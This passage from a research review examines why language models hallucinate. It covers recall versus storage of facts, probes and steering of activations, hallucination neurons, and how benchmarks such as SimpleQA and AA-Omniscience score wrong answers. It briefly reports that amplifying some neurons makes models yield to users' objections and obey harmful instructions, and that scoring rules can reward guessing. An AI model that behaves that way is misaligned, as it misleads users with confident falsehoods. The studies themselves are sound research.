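Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking helped more with the obscure facts and cut that gap to 12.5 points. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text.

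Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already reported the trouble with reverse questions in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, which *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) says was meant to rule out help from pretraining. When the question followed the order of the training sentences, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, accuracy was 0.1%. In a second group of facts, the training sentences put the name first. When given those descriptions and asked for the names, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

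GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't answer when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how often GPT-4's training text mentions the celebrity first and how often the parent, so this result is more tentative than the one with invented facts.

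Almost all of the 13 models in the Wikipedia study also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. But in the multiple-choice versions, the reverse questions were no harder, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the connection in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish this, because a model could pick the right band out of four using only the direct link from each band to its first venue. The storage questions don't settle it either, because they always ask for the thing mentioned second. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models trained with methods that reduce the reversal curse, and found signs that even these models store the two directions as separate entries. The models could answer reverse questions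 only if training had made them predict the answer. A model might therefore store the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk but not the link back, in which case some of these recall failures would really be missing entries.

Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. This is consistent with the reverse link being either missing or only hard to recall, since a model that first lists Manchester bands can then use the direct link for each.

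Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at producing answers without making it worse at recognising them. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on one specialist domain cut a model's accuracy on open trivia questions from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The two kinds of test covered different facts, so this comparison can't show that the forgotten trivia was still stored in the model. The result fits the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, in which new facts interfered with old ones.

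### Could the passage give the answer away?

The finding that leading models store nearly everything depends on the two storage questions, but a model might answer these by guessing from context. An article about Oasis is likely to mention Manchester, which has a limited number of clubs, so a model that had never stored the fact might still guess the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by rejecting facts that seemed guessable and by testing storage without thinking enabled. Some of their passages clearly avoid the problem. One stops just before the name of the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Nothing in it suggests the name Bobby Paterson, so a right answer is good evidence of storage.

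Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts with the same passages, so the passages don't give the answers away to every model. But a stronger model also has more knowledge of Manchester clubs to guess from. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would show how much guessing contributes.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, addressed the same problem with a much smaller hint. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer to continue from. Among answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Some of those corrections may be guesses, just as a person told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing it.

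To separate guessing from recognition, one test compared the right first token of an answer with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and that the model had considered about equally likely. The questions were ones where the right token wasn't among the model's leading candidates. The wrong token changed the model's answer about as often as the right one did. But all four models tested continued more confidently from the right token in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The models recognised something about the right answer, but the preference is small enough that many of their correct answers could still be guesses. Some of the 95–98% in the Wikipedia study may also be informed guessing, although the hints and the models were different.

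Sok and colleagues then tried to find the right first character without using the answer. They had Llama-3.1 8B continue from 36 different first characters and scored the model's confidence in each continuation. This helped little, because although the model was more confident after the right character than after most others, it was usually even more confident after the one that began its own wrong answer.

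Even if every storage result is sound, the 95–98% figure applies only to facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers probably give it priority in training and other websites copy it widely. A model could encode nearly all of those facts without encoding Adam Kalai's birthday or dissertation title, which are a different kind of fact.

A recall failure is also not always a confident error. The grade ignores abstentions, so a model that declined seven times and answered wrongly once would get a grade of zero. Abstentions and other ungradable responses were rare, so most of these failures were false answers. But the prompt asked for the answer alone, which discouraged abstaining and hedging, as the request for a bare date did with DeepSeek-V3. In an ordinary conversation, some of the same answers might have come with an "I think". A model could also fail by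 naming a different club each time, in which case repeated sampling would have revealed its uncertainty.

### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

Thinking can help a model recall a single fact, such as the name of a club, as well as solve problems with several steps. In models trained to use it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered less than a fifth of the facts they hadn't encoded.

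Calderon and colleagues considered three ways thinking might help. It might make answers more varied, so that a model that had got all eight answers wrong gets two right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer, going from Oasis to Manchester to a well-known Manchester club. Or it might help the model recall a fact it has stored. More variety would make answers less consistent, but the models trained to think became more consistently right. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, did become less consistent. Inference is harder to exclude, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would reason from. Calderon and colleagues favour recall mainly because one-step facts don't need a chain of reasoning.

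In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested what thinking contributes by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler questions about people and places. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the additional computation must account for part of the gain. Very long filler was counterproductive, and no amount of filler matched real thinking over repeated attempts.

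The content of the thinking matters too. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered "Birendra". Gekhman and colleagues then switched thinking off and put the facts from that list in the prompt, except the statement that gave the answer. The model still answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, related facts helped more than filler did.

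The model recalls these related facts from the same memory, so some of them are false. On the simpler set, 71.1% of attempts with only correct intermediate facts reached the right answer, compared with 32.2% of attempts with at least one false fact. A hard question could cause both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with a false intermediate fact were still right less often. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8%, but the researchers checked those facts with a search engine, which a model answering from memory doesn't have.

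Training may improve how models use thinking to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't do this as well as they could by default. Telling them to think step by step helps them answer trivia questions, though they don't need that instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions can also help them recall more.

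### When a familiar association overrides known facts

A model can also recall each fact separately and still give a wrong answer to a question that depends on them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One asks the model to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, given a description of a prominent theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The description fits both men until the last detail, which rules out Einstein. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had.

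The tests covered models from four companies, each at a lower and a higher thinking setting. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the lower setting chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across all eight settings, the share of errors where the model had answered both correctly ranged from 36% to 80%. The model had answered both incorrectly in at most 5.5% of errors.

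These shares probably overstate what the models knew, because random guessing would get two yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time. More convincingly, when the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings and had an error rate of 3.4% in the worst. They could compare the two people when given the facts, so the difficulty was in recalling the right fact while choosing.

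Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to common associations in training text. Einstein's name appears with the Nobel Prize so often that models favour him when a question mentions the prize, even if the question is about someone who never won. Many models also recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, because short distances are usually associated with walking. On 500 everyday choices with similarly misleading cues, error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

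The models did not simply choose the more famous person. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45–57% of the questions that models got wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models' answers depend instead on the link between a particular person and a particular prize, post or field. They couldn't count those links in the training text, so their results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The questions also forced a choice between two names, so they don't show how often such errors occur when a model can abstain or answer freely.

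### Rarity in the training text

These results are compatible with the view that models err because a fact was rare in training. They don't contradict the singleton-rate bound, which concerns facts that never appeared in the training sample, because the Wikipedia facts very probably did appear. Rarity also still mattered in these tests, although Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the obscure facts it failed to recall directly. In smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B, obscurity made a much larger difference to whether a fact was stored at all.

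The results undermine the assumption that a model lacks a fact whenever it gives a wrong answer. A leading model that gets an obscure question wrong may answer it correctly when given a passage from the article or time to think. In the questions about scientists, the model may have had both facts and still chosen the wrong person. More training text wouldn't necessarily fix either error, but repeating a fact more often or stating it in the opposite order might make it easier to recall.

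Adam Kalai's birthday may still be a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for it, as expected of a model that had learned only the format, but weak recall could also produce different dates. To find out which explanation is right, someone would need to find a web page from before the model's training that gives the date, and prompt the model with the text leading up to it.

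## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can read a model's internal computations instead of inferring what it stores from what it writes. They can also change those computations to see whether the answer changes. They have used both methods, mostly on small open models, to study why a model answers when it should abstain.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer is right:

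p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers fit w and b to examples they have already labelled right or wrong, so a probe needs labels during training but not afterwards.

A successful probe shows only that the activations correlate with whether the answer is right. The model may not use that information. For example, obscure names might produce a recognisable activation pattern that predicts errors, even if no later part of the model uses it.

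To test for causation, researchers intervene. They can set some activations to zero, or add a chosen direction d to them with a strength α:

h_new = h + α × d

Steering adds a direction d, scaled by a factor α, to the model's activations. If this changes the output and random directions of the same size don't, then the effect is specific to d. But a large α can produce activations that never occur in normal use, so steering may exaggerate d's usual role.

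Researchers also need to decide which directions to study. A single neuron, one unit in a layer, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large set. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, so the labels are interpretations.

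### The familiar-name circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximation of the model with 30 million features and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others on a given prompt. They then checked the results by intervening in the real model.

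When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about him with "pickleball". The difference came from a group of features the researchers labelled "can't answer". The chat format activates these features, so the model declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

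The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-name and known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

This circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested detail is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active for him, and suppressing them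 strongly enough made the model decline.

The same thing could have happened when DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai, whose name appears on many papers, but nobody has traced that answer. The account is incomplete even for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the other interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The Karpathy example therefore shows that this kind of error can occur, but not how often.

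Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features by a more systematic search. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types. One feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", but not on the real names.

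The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's parameters made it decline much less often, and strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. With the known-name feature strengthened, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also strong, since the added direction was about twice the size of the activations.

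Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to the new behaviour of declining to answer. They also found a way the features may affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, certain components copy details from the name to the place where the model writes its answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these components draw less on the name, even when the name was famous.

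### Answers a model can recognise but doesn't write

A model's activations can help predict whether a particular answer is correct, which is different from whether a name is familiar. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had answered correctly. The probes read activations at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, whereas earlier probes usually read them at the end of the question or the response. On trivia questions, probing one version of Mistral-7B at the answer gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token and 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities.

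They also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. On those questions, the activations contained information that the model's choice of answer didn't reflect.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. They pair right answers with wrong ones and define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can be external, computed from the model's output probabilities, or internal, computed by a probe. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

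They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 random answers and added the correct one if it was missing. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
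|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities rank three of them correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. But the probe gives "Volvo Buses", one of the right answers, less than a 50% chance of being right. A perfect score on this measure therefore means that every right answer ranked above every wrong one, even if the probe gave a right answer a low probability.

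Across the three models, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts.

Choosing the candidate answer with the highest probe score brought a smaller practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2% for the models' ordinary answers to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

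These results fit the behavioural evidence that models store facts they fail to recall. But the probe only had to pick out a right answer that the researchers supplied, as in a multiple-choice test, which is easier than producing one. The researchers also didn't intervene in the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could use this information when writing an answer.

### Errors made with high certainty

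In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for false answers that a model gives without internal signs of doubt. A developer who made the model abstain whenever it showed such signs would miss these errors. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly every time and added a short introduction. In one version, the user asked for help with a big school project. In another, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, two students were taking a test on which guessing was better than leaving a blank. The model then answered some of the questions incorrectly.

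The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In two versions of Mistral-7B, 10% to 40% of the errors had certainty above the threshold. The results were similar for Llama and Gemma models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

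Chance doesn't easily explain these errors. With certainty measured by first-token probability, Llama's high-certainty errors on trivia questions under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Fine-tuning on instructions seems to have made certainty less informative. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the fine-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

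Simhi and colleagues chose introductions that produced errors, so their percentages don't describe ordinary use. They also measured certainty from the model's outputs rather than its activations, which leaves open whether a probe could have detected the same errors.

Orgad and colleagues provide some evidence that repeated errors are hard to identify with probes. They trained probes on a model's activations to recognise how its 30 answers to a question were distributed. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Because the test separated each pattern from all the others, it doesn't directly measure how well a probe can tell a consistent mistake from a consistent right answer.

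### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that a tiny share of neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, predicted hallucinations in six models. They trained a classifier on trivia questions with a penalty that forced it to use few neurons. The classifier labelled 70% to 84% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons.

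The classifier also worked on most other sets of questions, including some about invented things, such as who makes a nonexistent medicine called "volor pri octacap". On the questions about invented things, it was 96.7% accurate for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the study, but only 43.1% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, worse than with the random neurons. The selected neurons also predicted errors in the base models, which suggests that the signal arises in pretraining.

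Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's objections and obey harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons cause excessive compliance, which includes answering without knowledge. However, all four tests measured compliance, not accuracy on ordinary factual questions.

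In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) identified nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predicted errors on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.81. They tested accuracy directly by switching these neurons off, and it fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues treat the small but statistically significant drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But if the neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy, so the result doesn't support this way of removing hallucinations.

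They also found that the classifier's choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had left out, and when retrained on resampled data, the classifier selected a partly different set. A classifier that must use few neurons will pick one from a group of neurons that carry much the same information, so its choice doesn't show where in the model hallucination occurs.

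Steering with a probe's direction has been no more successful at correcting answers. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers, then added it at six strengths to the activations of seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. This corrected none of the wrong answers. They changed only one layer at one position, so a broader intervention might do better. But a direction shared by thousands of wrong answers can hardly contain the particular fact each one needs. It might still indicate when a model should abstain, which this experiment didn't measure. The steering by Ferrando and colleagues did change whether a model declined to answer, but it didn't supply missing facts either.

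### Real-time probes for invented names

A probe can be useful without a causal role if it warns a reader in time. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token as the model writes it and flag invented names, dates and citations. To get training labels, they asked models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each name or date with a web search.

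A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. Training a small set of additional parameters alongside the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. The probe needs only one pass through the model, whereas semantic entropy requires the model to answer repeatedly. As a proof of concept, the researchers also had a system abstain when the probe's score was high.

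The labels were imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In a separate test, the labelling system found 81% of deliberately inserted errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged names and dates. The researchers also counted a name as hallucinated if the search found too little information to decide, so the probe may have learned partly to flag obscure names, including real ones.

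Probes trained on one model could also detect hallucinations in text written by other models. The probed model has no access to the writing model's activations, so the signal must depend at least partly on how the probed model processes the text. That is useful for detection, but it isn't evidence that the writing model registered its own error.

### Is there a general internal marker of truth?

Some researchers think that models represent truth in much the same way whatever the subject. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) describes an influential study in which Marks and Tegmark found that a linear direction separated true statements from false ones, and that probes trained on simple statements also worked on more complex ones. If such a direction worked across subjects, a developer could train one probe on trivia and use it to check answers about law or medicine.

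Orgad and colleagues tested whether models have a universal signal of truth by training probes on each of ten sets of questions and applying them to the others. Most probes did better than chance on the other sets, but little better than a score based only on output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly cases where the two sets required similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have several signals of truth, each specific to a skill.

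Vaddi and Vaddi reached a similar conclusion about hallucination neurons. In five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains. However, the domains included sentiment analysis of financial news, moral judgement and detection of code vulnerabilities. Errors in these tasks are different from stating a false birthday, so the result is evidence against a marker for every kind of error, but much weaker evidence against a marker for errors in factual recall.

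The evidence for factual questions is more favourable. Cavus and colleagues found that classifiers trained on any one of three sets of questions (general trivia, biomedical questions or web searches) did better than chance on the other two. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on names and similar details also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems. But probes trained on short answers did worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

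Results may also depend on which layers researchers read. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, trained a classifier on all of a model's layers at once, because the useful layer may vary by task. They report that it did better than single-layer probes on unfamiliar subjects. On familiar ones, the improvement was often less than two points, and for Llama 3.1 8B a simple measure of output uncertainty did slightly better than the classifier.

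Yona and colleagues interpret failed probes and high-certainty errors as signs that models often lack the information needed to separate true answers from false ones. That may be true, but a probe can also fail because it learned cues specific to its training questions, or because it read the wrong layer or token. Roy and colleagues found that output confidence beat their probes in every model with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.752 to 0.671 in Qwen2.5-7B. Their probes read only the end of the question and the first few tokens of the response, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the clearest signal at the answer itself.

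The successful probes may also be detecting familiarity rather than truth. A right answer is usually more familiar to the model than a wrong one, so a probe that detected only familiarity would pass most of these tests, but it would also label popular myths as true. To distinguish truth from familiarity, researchers would need to test probes on obscure truths and widely repeated falsehoods.

Current evidence suggests that similar factual questions may share an internal signal of truth, but that a universal marker of truth is implausible. The studies used models that are now old or small. The largest open model, Llama-3.3-70B, dates from 2024, and the 2026 experiments on neurons and steering used models with at most 8 billion parameters. None tested the leading models of late 2026.

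## Benchmarks graded against known answers

Researchers usually get the labels for training a probe by comparing a model's answers with known ones. Factuality benchmarks use the same comparison. The model sees only the question, but grading its answer still requires a source text, because every entry in the answer key came from a web page, a book or a database.

### Questions with one stable answer

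An early benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. Bang and colleagues report that it has since leaked into training data, that some of its reference answers are wrong, and that its scoring penalises models too heavily. OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, when older trivia sets had become too easy. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they built SimpleQA's answer key.

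Each question had to have a single answer that wouldn't change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. The writer had to ask which city or which company. A question about a television character's partner had to name the season. The writer also linked a web page that supported the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The question stayed only if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two websites.

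In SimpleQA, a language model compares each response with the answer key and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted, which it can do without having memorized the fact. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. Under their rules, a wrong answer is incorrect even if the model hedges it. If "James" is wrong, "it may be James, but please check" gets the same grade as "James", so the score doesn't separate confident errors from hedged ones.

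Later benchmarks automate more of the work. For the memory test in FACTS, Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users ask, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search tool, proposed an answer to each, and the researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported the answer. They then dropped every question that any of five open models answered correctly, and three people checked each of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro also marks the responses, and it finished second in the test. A mixed panel of graders from three companies produced the same ranking, which makes biased marking unlikely. But the matching ranking doesn't rule out bias in how the questions were selected, since questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't answer with search never reached the human checkers.

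A fixed set of questions can leak into training data, as TruthfulQA did. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues avoid this by having a model write 5,000 new questions for each evaluation. The model writes each question from a section of a Wikipedia article and answers it from the same section. They checked a sample of these answers and found that 97.2% were right. HalluLens also includes questions about invented animals, medicines and shops, for which the correct answer is that the thing doesn't exist.

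### Mistakes in the answer key

Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions. After setting aside marking errors and that person's mistakes, they found that 2.8% of the questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, some had two right answers, and some had answers on which reputable sources disagreed. For example, Wikipedia and the History channel's website disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

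Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make *SimpleQA Verified*. Many of the questions they removed were repetitive, including most of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Near the end, they checked 1,218 remaining questions for conflicting sources and removed 145 (12%). That is well above the 3% error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated for the whole set. Part of the difference may arise because Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong. When the answer key is wrong, a model that knows the fact is marked wrong, so favouring these questions also favours ones with faulty keys.

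Numerical answers were also hard to grade. The key gave 2,111,578 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the original grader rejected a model's answer of 2,111,532. Haas and colleagues therefore added an acceptable range to each numerical answer. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4, so a two-point difference between models can come from how strictly numbers are graded.

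People also copy errors when they build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from older tests of mathematics and general knowledge in later benchmarks whose builders had assumed the answers were correct.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

SimpleQA's summary score is the F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among those the model attempted. For c right answers, n questions and m attempts, it simplifies to

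F = 2c / (n + m)

Attempting one more question, with probability p of being right, adds an average of 2p to the numerator of the F-score and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score on average whenever p is more than half the F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains on average from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai with pointing out this weakness, and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

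AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the size of the penalty, which Kalai and colleagues recommend including.

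Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna marks each response as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The two main measures besides plain accuracy are:

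net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that abstains on everything gets 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It is easy to misread as the share of questions that a model gets wrong, as these three imaginary models show:

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
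|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 | 1 | 9% | 90% | 81 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 25% | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 80 |

The model with 90 right answers has a hallucination rate of 90%, although it answered only 9% of the questions wrongly. The model with 60 right answers made one more error, but its rate is 25% because it abstained on 30 questions. If it learned the answers to those 30 and changed in no other way, it would become the model in the last row, and its rate would rise from 25% to 100% with no new errors.

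The rate measures only how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one. It helps show whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but not how many false answers a user should expect. On the first version of the benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly.

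Other benchmarks use the same name for different fractions. HalluLens divides wrong answers by attempted answers. The results that Bang and colleagues published for two older models can be converted from one definition to another:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12% | 43% |
| Attempted questions (HalluLens) | 27% | 45% |
| Responses that were not correct (AA-Omniscience) | 17% | 91% |

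Llama declined to answer more than half of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 4%. When the same responses were scored under two definitions of hallucination, GPT-4o hallucinated less than twice as often as Llama under one and more than five times as often under the other.

On 1 November 2026, the best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon (High), followed by 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Max, Default Fallback) and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Max, Default Fallback). The brackets show the test settings, such as how much the model thinks. Claude Fable 5.1 (Max, Default Fallback) had the highest accuracy, 68%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (High) and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon (High).

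The formulas give the figures that this summary of the leaders leaves out:

| Model variant | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | About 59% | About 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max, Default Fallback) | 68% | About 22% | About 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels one right answer, which puts Gemini 4 Carbon ahead. Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. With a penalty of 3 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

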